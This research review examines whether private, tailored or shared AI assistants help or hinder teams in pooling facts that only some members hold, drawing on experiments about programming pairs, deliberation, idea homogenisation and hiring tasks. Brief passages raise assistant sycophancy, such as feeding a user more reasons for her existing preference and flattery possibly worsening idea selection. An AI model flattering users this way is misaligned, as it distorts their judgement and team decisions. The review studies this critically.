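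Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, studied ten pairs of computer science students who already knew each other. Each pair worked on programming problems over a video call for 17 minutes at a time. In one session, they shared an AI assistant that addressed them both. In another, each had a personal assistant whose messages the partner could not see. In a third, each student worked alone with an assistant. The assistants ran on GPT-4.1-mini and offered hints whenever the students had neither typed nor spoken for five seconds.

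| | Shared assistant | Personal assistants | Alone with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How disruptive students found it (1 to 7) | 2.71 | 6.18 | 6.01 |
| Felt responsibility to understand suggestions before using them (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 2.60 | 2.80 |
| Suggestions that students used, discussed or followed up | 67.2% | 45.0% | 83.1% |
| Remarks that gave reasons for a proposal | 5.34% | 2.62% | 0% |
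| Code written entirely by the AI | 1.4% | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| Average number of subtasks completed, out of three | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The remarks that gave reasons are the most relevant to pooling, because explaining a proposal is one way to share a fact that others don't know. Students made such remarks about twice as often with the shared assistant as with personal ones. But Daryanto and colleagues only tested for a difference between working in pairs and working alone, so the difference between shared and personal assistants may be due to chance.

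In interviews, one student said that when partners had personal assistants, they used AI differently and weren't working towards a shared goal. Another valued the shared assistant because otherwise his partner "could be referencing something that I don't see". A third wanted a button that would show his partner part of a private exchange so he would not have to describe it.

Personal assistants were also useful to one student, who liked to check half-formed ideas privately and raise them only if they seemed relevant. That could help a shy team member speak up, but it could also lead her to drop a fact that her colleagues would have recognised as important. For example, Ana's assistant has not read x3, which makes x2 more important, so it might tell her that x2 is a minor point.

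Students' ratings differed greatly between personal and shared assistants, but some of their behavior did not. They felt much less responsible for understanding suggestions from a personal assistant, yet they copied hardly any AI-written code in either paired session. They also made nearly as many remarks on average with personal assistants (134) as with a shared one (144). The number of completed subtasks did not differ significantly between sessions.

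Ten pairs are too few to rule out moderate effects on performance. The shared assistant could also speak aloud while the personal ones only sent text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of privacy. Students may well find it disruptive to read a message while a partner is talking. Partners received the same facts about the problem, and the personal assistants did not adapt to their users' opinions.

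A system that passes private messages on to the group would remove some of this separation, but the group also has to take those messages seriously. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups in South Korea, each with three senior members and one junior. Some groups had a system like the one Lee and colleagues built for junior members. Decisions followed the seniors' preferences in 80% of cases across all conditions, including those without AI. The paper argues that hiding who had written a message led the group to discount it as machine-written.

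### Working side by side instead of together

The students in Daryanto and colleagues' study had to keep talking because they shared one code editor and only one of them typed at a time. Teams that divide up their work have less reason to talk.

Sankaran and Banerjee asked twelve AI researchers, in three teams of four, to produce an empirical paper in 100 minutes. The researchers could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked. Members of all three teams worked in separate AI sessions and then had trouble combining their results, a pattern Sankaran and Banerjee call "AI-induced research silos".

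In one team, Claude drafted a hypothesis summary full of unexplained acronyms, and teammates who had not seen the session struggled to follow it. In another, one member combined everyone's work using their own judgement. The third team wrote during the session that AI was a "multiplier for personal work not team work". When Sankaran and Banerjee asked afterwards what the teams would change, every team wanted to stop working in parallel and go through the stages one after another, and nobody wanted a stronger model.

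Observers also tracked 33 AI responses. Teams accepted one, modified five and visibly rejected none. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27. Members may have judged those responses privately, or the observers may have been too busy to keep up, so the missing records don't show that teams used them unchecked.

The pilot cannot show that AI caused the silos. It had no teams without AI, and any four people with 100 minutes to write a paper might divide the work and struggle to combine it. Nobody scored the papers' quality either. Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge these limits and say that clearer roles or more practice might solve the problem without new tools.

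A larger study offers controlled evidence for one part of the worry. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 knowledge workers to imagine doing various work tasks with or without AI, and then to say how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help. People were less inclined to ask after imagining work with AI, especially for brainstorming. They were more inclined to ask when the AI was in a workspace that colleagues could see than when its use was hidden from colleagues.

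If Ana asks Ben fewer questions, he has fewer cues to mention x3. Brainstorming gives colleagues many such cues, so brainstorming together less could matter more than asking each other fewer questions about how to format a spreadsheet. Chow and colleagues point out that using AI for routine questions may also spare coworkers some unnecessary interruptions.

However, the participants were predicting what they would do in imagined situations, and people may act differently when a colleague is present. The study also did not measure whether fewer requests for help led to worse decisions. The number of remarks in Daryanto and colleagues' study suggests that private assistants need not reduce conversation much if the work requires people to talk.

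### A private conversation before the meeting

One large experiment put a private AI conversation before group discussion, much as Ana talks to her assistant the evening before the meeting. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

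Everyone read the same short introduction and stated an opinion. Some participants then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a third group watched an unrelated video. Each participant then discussed the policy by text with two others who had prepared the same way.

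Li and colleagues rated the quality of each discussion on an index of reasoned arguments, respect for other people and their counterarguments, and attempts to find common ground. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, which means about 62% of them did better than the typical video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing, so having thought about the subject does not fully explain the benefit.

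The chatbot also affected when people changed their minds. Before the discussion, about 30% of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. During the discussion, the chatbot's users changed their minds less than the video group did. The total change in opinion was about the same in all three conditions.

This is evidence that a private assistant can prepare people to talk to one another. It is weaker evidence about whether they would pool their facts, because everyone had read the same introduction and the policies had no correct answer. A discussion could score well on this index if the participants argued thoughtfully and respectfully about facts they all knew.

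The chatbot also helped mainly in groups whose members disagreed. In the 303 groups with both supporters and opponents, it raised discussion quality by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the video. In the 88 groups without opposing views, discussion quality was similar after all three kinds of preparation. Ana's team is like these 88 groups, since all three members favour Y.

The discussion scores may also be biased, because the same model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, ran the reflective conversations and scored the discussions. Participants might have picked up ways of arguing that this model rates highly. Li and colleagues found that its scores agreed well with those of a second model and with human judgements of 108 messages, which makes a large bias less likely.

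More important for tailored assistants, Li and colleagues instructed the chatbot to be neutral and to ask questions instead of giving answers, and they say their result does not represent ordinary commercial chatbots. A sycophantic assistant would also let Ana explain her preference for Y, but might then give her more reasons for it. The neutral chatbot would ask what she knows and what she merely assumes, which could prompt her to ask Ben for information the next day, but Li and colleagues did not test whether it does.

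### The missing experiment

Other researchers have varied how closely an assistant fits its user, but not in teams whose members pool separate facts. Conlon and Schwardmann varied how strongly an assistant took people's side, and each person decided alone. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks as investments after talking to an AI adviser. The researchers separately varied whether the adviser matched its style to the user and whether it fitted its arguments to the user's context. They kept the underlying evidence the same, which is the right way to isolate the effect of tailoring, but they did not study teams either.

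Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) gave 331 people either a generic assistant or one that used their psychological profile and an interview about how they worked. Each person completed a marketing task for an invented company. The personalisation was meant to help people work better, so it was closer to adapting the assistant's manner than to making it echo the user's opinions.

*Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* comes closest to studying an agreeable AI in group work. In this 2025 experiment, pairs of students worked with an AI that they believed was another student. Some pairs had a supportive AI that sought consensus, and others had one that challenged them. However, both members of a pair shared the same AI, so it could not tell each of them something different.

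The table sets out what each of the main studies covered.

| | People worked in groups | Members received different facts | Each person had a private assistant | Researchers varied how far it fitted the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Córdova and colleagues | Yes | Yes | In one condition | No |
| Daryanto and colleagues | Yes, in pairs | No | In two conditions | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | In one condition, before the discussion | No |
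| Conlon and Schwardmann | No | No | In two conditions | Yes |
| Kelley and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A direct test could reuse Córdova and colleagues' hiring task, but with information sheets that lead all three members to the same wrong candidate and a private assistant for each member to talk to before the group meets. Each assistant would have only its user's information sheet. In half the groups, the assistants would also be told which candidate their user preferred and would adapt to that preference. Any difference between the two sets of groups would be due to tailoring, since privacy and access to facts would be the same.

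The researchers would need to record both which facts members mentioned and how members voted after hearing them, because decisions in Córdova and colleagues' private groups improved without a significant rise in the number of unshared facts mentioned.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If about half the groups normally succeeded, it would need close to 400 groups in each condition, or about 2,400 people in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall of ten percentage points. An experiment with 46 groups per condition would reliably detect only differences of nearly 30 points or more. Small experiments could therefore miss a harm that would matter to an organisation whose teams make hundreds of decisions a year.

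## Would giving everyone the same untailored assistant make members think alike?

Giving everyone the same untailored assistant would probably make members think somewhat more alike, at least in the ideas they come up with. This matters because the harm of tailored assistants depends on what a team would use instead, and the obvious alternative is one general-purpose model that answers everyone the same way. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all consult that model, their ideas may become more similar, and so may their mistakes. The evidence is fairly good for stories and product ideas but thinner for decisions.

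### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some had no AI, while others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence starting idea, once or up to five times. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

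Stories from writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most. But stories from writers with access to AI were more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each story into a list of numbers representing its content (an embedding) and measured its similarity, on a scale from 0 to 100, to the average of the others in its group. Similarity scores for stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points. Access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity by 0.9 points, or 10.7% of that span, and access to five raised it by 0.7 points.

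The stories also resembled the AI's ideas about 5% more than unaided stories did, so writers seem to have anchored on those ideas. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), which compares human and AI-assisted ideas across four studies, reports larger differences. In one set of solutions, the average similarity to the centre of the set was 0.61 without AI and between 0.74 and 0.82 with it, depending on the prompt.

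### Do newer models still give everyone the same answer?

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind" after asking 25 models for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers fell into two main groups, comparing time to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 answers these models gave, 80.5% compared time to a river, so the newer models' answers were also mostly alike.

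Schaeffer and colleagues dispute much of the rest. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried. They also questioned Jiang and colleagues' rule of counting two answers as alike if their similarity exceeded 0.8, because 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas exceeded it too. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison. People asked for a metaphor about time may well think of a river first. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the models' answers more varied, and a team could change its prompts without telling the assistant anything about its members.

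Similar answers don't necessarily lead to similar work. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, where everyone in a contest works on the same data problem. After the release of ChatGPT, programs within a contest became more alike in their wording, but Burtch found no significant change in how varied their approaches were.

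The clearest convergence was in the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's results repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42. Variable names and data-loading code also became more alike, but competitors' choices of machine-learning algorithm did not. Burtch attributes the difference to competitors telling the AI which method to use and leaving the details to it.

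Teams may delegate more than Kaggle competitors do, and meetings often reward agreement, whereas contests reward finding something rivals missed. Burtch also found that approaches were slightly more alike in contests with more AI-written comments, though the link was about half as strong as the one for wording. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding in its review of earlier research that sameness is "a structural property of current LLMs" and not just a matter of style.

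### Making the same mistakes

Similar answers are most costly when they are wrong. Averaging several people's estimates usually helps because their errors partly cancel, and they cancel less if everyone errs in the same direction. If *n* forecasters are unbiased, each has errors with variance *σ*², and every pair of them has an error correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error is

*σ*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

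Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. With three forecasters and a correlation of 0.2, averaging removes 53% of the error variance. At 0.77 it removes only 15%, so giving Ana, Ben and Cleo assistants from three different companies might do little to restore their independence.

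The 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models' reasoning is. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Two forecasters who each say about 50% on a question that nobody could predict will therefore miss in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. The models are also old, although *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites work that found models' errors becoming more alike as they became more capable.

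Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasts had moved towards the models' after ChatGPT appeared, and found no significant effect after accounting for people moving towards the correct answer. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The Metaculus community was also much more accurate than the models, so it had little reason to copy them. Ordinary users may be easier to influence, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that an assistant's advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together.

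### Technical and commercial ideas at Procter & Gamble

Members of a real team often differ because they have different jobs. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), published in *Organization Science*, tested how AI affects those differences in a field experiment with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They developed solutions to real problems in their own business units during one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one commercial specialist and one person from research and development (R&D). About half the participants had an assistant built on GPT-4 and an hour's training in using it.

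Experts rated the solutions without knowing who had used AI.

| | Quality, compared with working alone without AI | Solutions rated in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alone without AI | baseline | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| Alone with AI | +0.37 standard deviations | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 standard deviations | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The experts scored how technical each solution was, from 1 to 7. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared with AI.

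Pairs showed a similar pattern. Without AI, their solutions tended to cluster towards the technical or the commercial end, and the paper suggests this depended on which member had more influence. With AI, the solutions formed a single cluster in the middle. The bimodality coefficient, which is higher when scores form two clusters, fell from 0.564 to 0.482. But an even spread of scores would give about 0.556, so the evidence that pairs without AI formed two clusters is weak.

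### Better integration or lost specialisation?

The paper interprets these results as AI helping people think beyond their own function. This is plausible, because GPT-4 has a good deal of general knowledge about manufacturing and marketing, and a commercial specialist may need only that to make her proposal workable. The more balanced solutions were not worse, since quality did not vary significantly with how technical a solution was.

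But an R&D colleague knows things about the company's products that general knowledge of manufacturing doesn't cover. He might remember, for example, that a similar material failed a test last year. GPT-4 has no access to that result, so it can help the commercial specialist write a technically literate proposal that repeats the mistake. The experts would score the proposal as balanced whether its technical content came from the colleague or from the model. In many of the solutions that people produced with AI, more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI, so some of the balance may have come from GPT-4.

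When AI was available, adding a second person raised average quality by only 0.02 standard deviations but roughly doubled the share of solutions in the top 10%, a borderline significant result (*p* = 0.061). Colleagues may still contribute something that AI can't, mainly to the best solutions. The experiment didn't control who knew which facts, so we can't tell from it whether pairs with AI pooled more or fewer of them. The researchers transcribed the pairs' conversations, and counting the specialist facts in them would help answer that question.

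The paper responds to the worry about sameness by reporting that the gap in quality between participants' best and worst ideas stayed about the same with AI. This doesn't settle whether participants' ideas became more alike, because a hundred people could propose the same excellent idea and the same poor one. Participants with AI were also somewhat worse at choosing among their ideas. They picked the best of their five initial ideas about 37% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs without AI. The paper considers possible explanations, including flattery from the assistant and people knowing less about ideas they had not fully developed themselves.

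### When the common assistant joins the conversation

An assistant shared by all the members in the team's chat can also displace some of what they would have written themselves. Nixon, Choi and colleagues studied this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026). According to *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026), 16 teams had two students and an AI teammate, and 17 teams had three students. Each team had an 18-minute text discussion of a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue.

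The AI talked more than either student in its team and contributed the least new information. Students with an AI teammate responded less to one another, and reported less belonging and lower status, than students in all-human teams. In a hidden-profile task, messages like the AI's could keep members from mentioning facts that only they know, or make those facts easy to miss.

Graffius points out that the teams with AI also had one fewer human, which by itself changes how people talk. The AI was a small model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, playing a fixed character, and the study had no strong measure of decision quality. So we can't conclude from the study that the teams with AI made worse decisions.

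Other experiments with students had mixed results. In *Coordinating Minds*, a poster from 2026, members of all-human teams reported learning more from one another and considering ideas more inclusively than members of teams with an AI. But *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found no significant difference in how much people contributed. Students sent a median of 10 messages without AI, 12 with a supportive AI and 11 with an AI that challenged them, and they split the conversation roughly equally in all three conditions.

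How often the assistant speaks may explain some of the disagreement. Córdova and colleagues' shared assistant spoke only when it rated a message as useful enough, and groups with it mentioned more unshared facts than groups without AI.

### Would tailoring keep members different?

If a shared assistant makes people think more alike, personalised ones might prevent that. Kelley and colleagues compared generic, partly personalised and fully personalised assistants in their experiment on marketing campaigns. They scored each campaign by how far it was from the average one, so higher scores mean less sameness.

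| | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI working alone | 31.8 |
| People with a generic assistant | 53.7 |
| People with a partly personalised assistant | 56.5 |
| People with a fully personalised assistant | 52.3 |

Involving a person made much more difference than personalising the assistant. Full personalisation helped only among the best third of campaigns, where it raised the score by 20.5 points over the generic assistant. Kelley and colleagues take this as a sign that personalisation counteracts sameness. But personalisation also improved quality, so the people who reached the top third with a personalised assistant may differ from those who reached it with a generic one, which makes the comparison less reliable. Kelley and colleagues also write in their introduction that personalisation "may mitigate or exacerbate homogenization" depending on how it structures common ground.

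Sharing an untailored assistant could make members think more alike while broadening what each one considers. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) studied AI agents that made choices on people's behalf. Personalised agents made choices that differed more from other people's but varied less from one choice to the next, while generic agents did the opposite. A team with personalised assistants might therefore consider a wider range of issues as a whole, while each member considers a narrower one. Ana would think about costs and Ben about deliveries, and the variety would help only if they then talked to each other.

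Superficial tailoring may not add variety. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, solutions produced with a randomly chosen persona were more alike (0.82) than those without one (0.76). Another option is to give people several assistants with different roles, such as one that proposes ideas and one that criticises them. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests this could expose writers to more possibilities, but also distract them.

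### Similar ideas and unshared facts

These studies measured how similar people's ideas, wording or estimates were, but solving a hidden profile depends on the facts members hold. In brainstorming, members contribute ideas, so two people with the same idea have less to offer each other. In the supplier choice, a model that was never given x3 can't remove it from Ben's notes. Even if Ana, Ben and Cleo used the same assistant and came to hold identical opinions and write nearly identical memos, each would still know two merits of X that the others don't.

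Using the same assistant can, however, affect whether they think those merits are worth mentioning. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* compared the parts of a text that models picked as important with the parts that people marked while reading. The models' choices matched one another better than they matched the readers'. If Ana asks which points in her notes matter most, the answer may reflect what models generally treat as important, and Ben and Cleo would get the same kind of answer.

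Suppose all six merits of X concern service, and an assistant has a 30% chance of dismissing points about service as minor. If a member's assistant dismisses them, she mentions neither of her two unshared merits. Otherwise she mentions both. If the assistants judge independently, Ana hears these merits from both Ben and Cleo 49% of the time. If all three members use one model that always gives the same judgement, she hears them from both 70% of the time and from neither 30% of the time.

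| | X ahead in Ana's count | Tie | Y ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants judge independently | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| One common judgement | 70% | 0% | 30% |

In both cases, Ana hears on average 2.8 of the four merits she is missing. The common judgement puts X ahead more often, because Ana needs facts from both colleagues and it helps if they speak up together. But it also produces more than three times as many outright failures. Over many decisions, the team would keep missing the same kind of fact, and no member's assistant would draw attention to it.

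An assistant in the meeting could have a similar influence through the words it uses. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) studied 20 teams of three or four people who solved problems over video with an AI assistant. It found that the AI affected the language members shared, what they paid attention to and how they understood the task. If the assistant always describes suppliers in terms of price, Cleo may come to think a point about service is off topic.

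Burtch's account of delegation suggests that members should be careful about letting the assistant choose their facts, since that choice is the most likely to follow the model's defaults. Ana delegates it when she asks the assistant to write her talking points. If she and the other two members pick their own points and ask only for help with the wording, their memos may sound the same but still contain six different merits of X.

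## Does it help to give the assistant the whole team's information?

An assistant that has never read Ben's notes can't tell Ana about x3, however well it handles the facts it has. Giving it everyone's facts can greatly improve decisions when those facts are complete. An assistant with only some of them may get a team to discuss more without choosing any better.

### A chatbot with all the facts, or a third of the team's sheets

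Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, tested both cases with the pilot-hiring task from Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' study of disagreement. The best candidate, here called Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the other three had four good and six bad. Every participant's sheet showed only three of Gamma's good points and all three bad ones, but all four good points and only two of the bad ones for each weaker candidate.

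The 215 participants, all students, spent ten minutes memorising their sheets, stated a preference and then talked face to face for up to half an hour. Some teams also had a laptop with a chatbot called Alex, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alex was a shared assistant, since every member could see the chat, and it did not adapt to anyone's views.

In 28 teams of three people, Alex had all 40 facts. In another 28 teams, Alex replaced the third person and had the sheet that person would have received. Another 25 teams of three people had no AI. The researchers told teams that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

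| | No AI | AI with every fact | AI with one member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28.0% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Shared facts that teams mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts that teams mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so only the teams with the fully informed AI did clearly better than chance. Teams with the partly informed AI mentioned about one and a half times as many unshared facts as teams without AI. But their coverage of shared facts rose by about the same factor, so they still covered shared facts more than unshared ones. With the fully informed AI, that difference almost disappeared.

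### Why the extra facts did not change decisions

Zercher and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to whether anyone could confirm what Alex told the team. When Alex had all 40 facts, at least one team member had read each of them, but when it had only the third sheet, nobody else could confirm the eight unshared facts on it.

The teams discussed those facts more than twice as much per person as teams in the other conditions did. They also asked Alex to repeat its information more often and questioned its answers more. On film, members often seemed more surprised by an unshared fact from Alex than by one from a person, but then they mostly returned to their initial views. About 86% of these teams chose a candidate whom at least one member had already preferred, and all eight teams that chose Gamma had a member who favoured Gamma before the discussion.

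Distrust is a plausible explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. Trust differed by only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the researchers asked how much participants trusted Alex overall, not whether they believed particular facts.

Alex's recommendations may also have affected the results. The partly informed Alex favoured one of the weaker candidates because the information on its sheet pointed to that candidate. Teams were right to doubt this recommendation, but they may have discounted Alex's facts as well. The conditions therefore differed both in whether anyone could confirm Alex's facts and in whether its recommendation was correct.

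A simple calculation suggests that a shortage of spoken facts was not the main problem. If a candidate's score is their good points minus their bad ones, a member's own sheet gives each weaker candidate 2 and Gamma 0. She is missing 16 facts, four about each candidate, and each one either adds a point to Gamma's score or takes one from a rival's. If she hears a fraction *u* of them, a rival's average score becomes 2 − 4*u* and Gamma's becomes 4*u*, so Gamma is ahead once *u* exceeds 0.25.

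| | *u* | Gamma's average score | A rival's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.39 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| AI with one member's share | 0.58 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| AI with every fact | 0.79 | 3.2 | −1.2 |
| Complete information | 1 | 4 | −2 |

So even the teams without AI mentioned enough facts, on average, to put Gamma ahead of a typical rival, yet about seven in ten chose somebody else. This calculation makes Gamma look easier to pick than it was, because it assumes that members mentioned facts evenly and remembered their own sheets. Gamma also had to beat all three rivals, including any whose bad points happened not to come up. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that people can hear the facts and give them too little weight. In the supplier example, the partly informed AI would have raised *p*, the chance that a fact comes up, without raising *w*, the weight that Ana gives it.

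### When the assistant can solve the problem alone

An AI that holds every fact largely removes the hidden profile. The researchers told Alex to compare the candidates' good and bad points and weigh all points equally. With all 40 facts, Alex could name Gamma by itself, and the team only had to ask it and believe the answer.

Of the 22 teams that got the complete list of facts from the fully informed Alex, 18 chose Gamma, compared with one of the six teams that didn't get the list. More diligent teams may have been more likely to ask for everything, so this doesn't prove that the list caused their success. The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing the facts from the effect of hearing a correct recommendation. Testing an assistant that listed the facts without recommending a candidate would help separate them.

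Nine of the 28 teams with the fully informed AI still chose wrongly. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' version of the task, all 19 groups succeeded when every member had read all the information. This comparison across experiments is rough, but it suggests that giving all the facts to a chatbot closed only a little more than half of the gap between 28% and 100% success.

These results may apply less to teams today, because the experiment used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and members had to type questions to it. A current assistant could count more reliably and point out, without being asked, facts missing from the discussion. People might also trust it more. That would help if it had all the facts, but if it had only a third of the sheets, more teams could accept a wrong recommendation.

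Teams with the partly informed AI also had two people instead of three. This kept the 40 facts distributed in the same way, and the researchers adjusted their measures of discussion for team size. But a team of two has one fewer person who might favour Gamma from the start, and nearly every successful team without a fully informed AI had such a person.

The result suggests that having the assistant give the source of each fact, for example "from Ben's notes on deliveries", would be an easy improvement. Ben could then confirm x3 in the meeting, and Ana would not have to rely on the assistant alone. Zercher and colleagues similarly advise organisations to tell teams what an AI can and can't do and to have them check its information against original sources. They did not test whether this would raise the 28.6%.

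### A common store in everyday work

Outside the laboratory, an assistant has the whole team's information only if people write down what they know, put it where the assistant can read it and keep it up to date. Lindley and colleagues followed a small scientific team that tried to do this between March and June 2026. The team worked with large biological datasets and kept its slides, notes, data definitions and earlier work in a repository called Common Context, which both its members and its AI agents could read.

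The repository let people and agents build on earlier work, and agents could use it to find connections between studies. But members could still interpret the same material differently. In some sessions, an agent asked the team a series of questions, one at a time. Three members each gave a different answer to one question, a disagreement they had not noticed before. They settled such differences by talking.

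Members did not always check the repository for updates, and it did not highlight changes. Agents also did not reliably bring up earlier material when it became relevant. A fact can therefore be in the repository and still not be shared in practice, as when neither Ana nor her assistant opens Ben's note about x3.

The store recorded reasons least well, so colleagues who took over a piece of work could often see what someone had done but not why. Much of the useful discussion took place around the screen while one person typed, and some of it never reached the agent. Lindley and colleagues found the same gap in a seven-person machine-learning team, where the trade-offs behind a decision mostly stayed in the memories of those who attended the meeting.

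This gap matters for hidden profiles because a conclusion is easier to write down than the facts behind it. If Ana records "prefer Y on cost", the store contains her preference but not x1 and x2. An assistant that reads three such entries will report that the team agrees on Y.

Lindley and colleagues also worked from their own shared repository, which had grown to 186 meeting transcripts. They found it hard to know what information an agent was using, and records of members' conversations with agents were not added to the repository. In a team that worked this way, anything Ana told her assistant the evening before the meeting would not be added either.

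These accounts cover three teams, one of them the researchers' own, with no comparison group. They show how a common store can fail, but not how often. A store may still be worth having, since the scientific team relied on one and built its other practices around it.

### How complete does the store have to be?

In the supplier choice, a few missing entries can change the recommendation. Any of three people could have written down each merit of Y, so the store probably contains all four, but each merit of X depends on a single person. If members write down only three of X's six merits, the assistant counts more merits for Y and recommends it, and the recommendation appears to draw on everything the team knows.

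Suppose each of X's six merits independently has the same chance of being in the store. The assistant needs at least five of them to put X ahead. Ana remembers x1 and x2 whether or not she wrote them down, so she needs only three of the other four from the store.

| Chance that each merit of X is in the store | X ahead in the assistant's count | X ahead in Ana's count after she reads the list |
|---|---|---|
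| 50% | 11% | 31% |
| 70% | 42% | 65% |
| 90% | 89% | 95% |

Ana does better than the assistant in every row because she can add what the store lacks. This assumes she reads the whole list and gives every fact full weight, which the experiments on human groups make doubtful. But if the records are incomplete, an assistant that lists the facts and asks what is missing should be safer than one that only names the best option. It could also point out that Cleo's notes contain nothing about X, which might mean she knows nothing about it or hasn't written down what she knows.

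### Products that offer a shared assistant

Companies already sell such tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an assistant that joins a team's channels in Slack, a workplace chat service. Everyone in a channel shares one Claude, and any member can see what it is doing or continue a conversation a colleague began. It remembers relevant information from the channel. If the team turns on another setting, it also brings up, without being asked, things it judges people need to know.

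When Claude Tag launched, Fortune (2026) contrasted it with Slack's Slackbot, which is a private assistant for each user. But people can also message Claude Tag privately, and it then answers using the tools that person has connected. Ana could use a shared assistant in the team's channel and a private one in her messages, both with the same name.

The assistant doesn't automatically read everything in a channel. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude receives only some of a thread's messages when a member calls it in partway through. It also stops following a channel's main conversation about 100 messages after its last post there, until someone mentions it again. It can look through the channel's history, but if Ben mentions x3 during a long exchange among people, the assistant may miss it.

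OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced conversations in which up to 20 people could talk with one another and a shared ChatGPT. The assistant did not use anyone's personal memory and kept no new memories from the chat. This protected privacy and removed one source of tailoring, but it also meant that the assistant would have x3 only if someone put it in the chat.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users could not start or join new group chats from July 9, 2026, and existing chats were to become read-only. OpenAI cited simplicity and said it was still looking for ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative. In May 2026, it had made "workspace agents" generally available to organisations. One person can build an agent for a whole team to use.

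All this comes from the products' makers and describes what the features let teams do. It doesn't show that teams with these products pool their facts.

### Permissions can keep facts apart

A shared assistant needs rules about who may learn what. In Claude Tag, administrators choose which tools and data Claude can use in each channel, and everyone in that channel works with the same access. In Anthropic's example, an assistant for sales staff does not pass its memories to one for engineers. Private channels can have access to extra material. Administrators can also view, edit and delete the assistant's memories.

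Memory has similar boundaries. Claude keeps notes for each channel. It can also save notes from public channels for use throughout the workspace, but notes it saves in a private channel stay there.

These boundaries protect sensitive data, but they can also preserve a hidden profile. Suppose Ana works in finance, Ben in logistics and Cleo in customer service, and each department has a private channel. The assistant in Ana's channel can't read the notes from Ben's, so it would recommend Y for the same reason Ana does. Someone would have to create a channel for the supplier decision and connect the relevant documents from all three departments to it.

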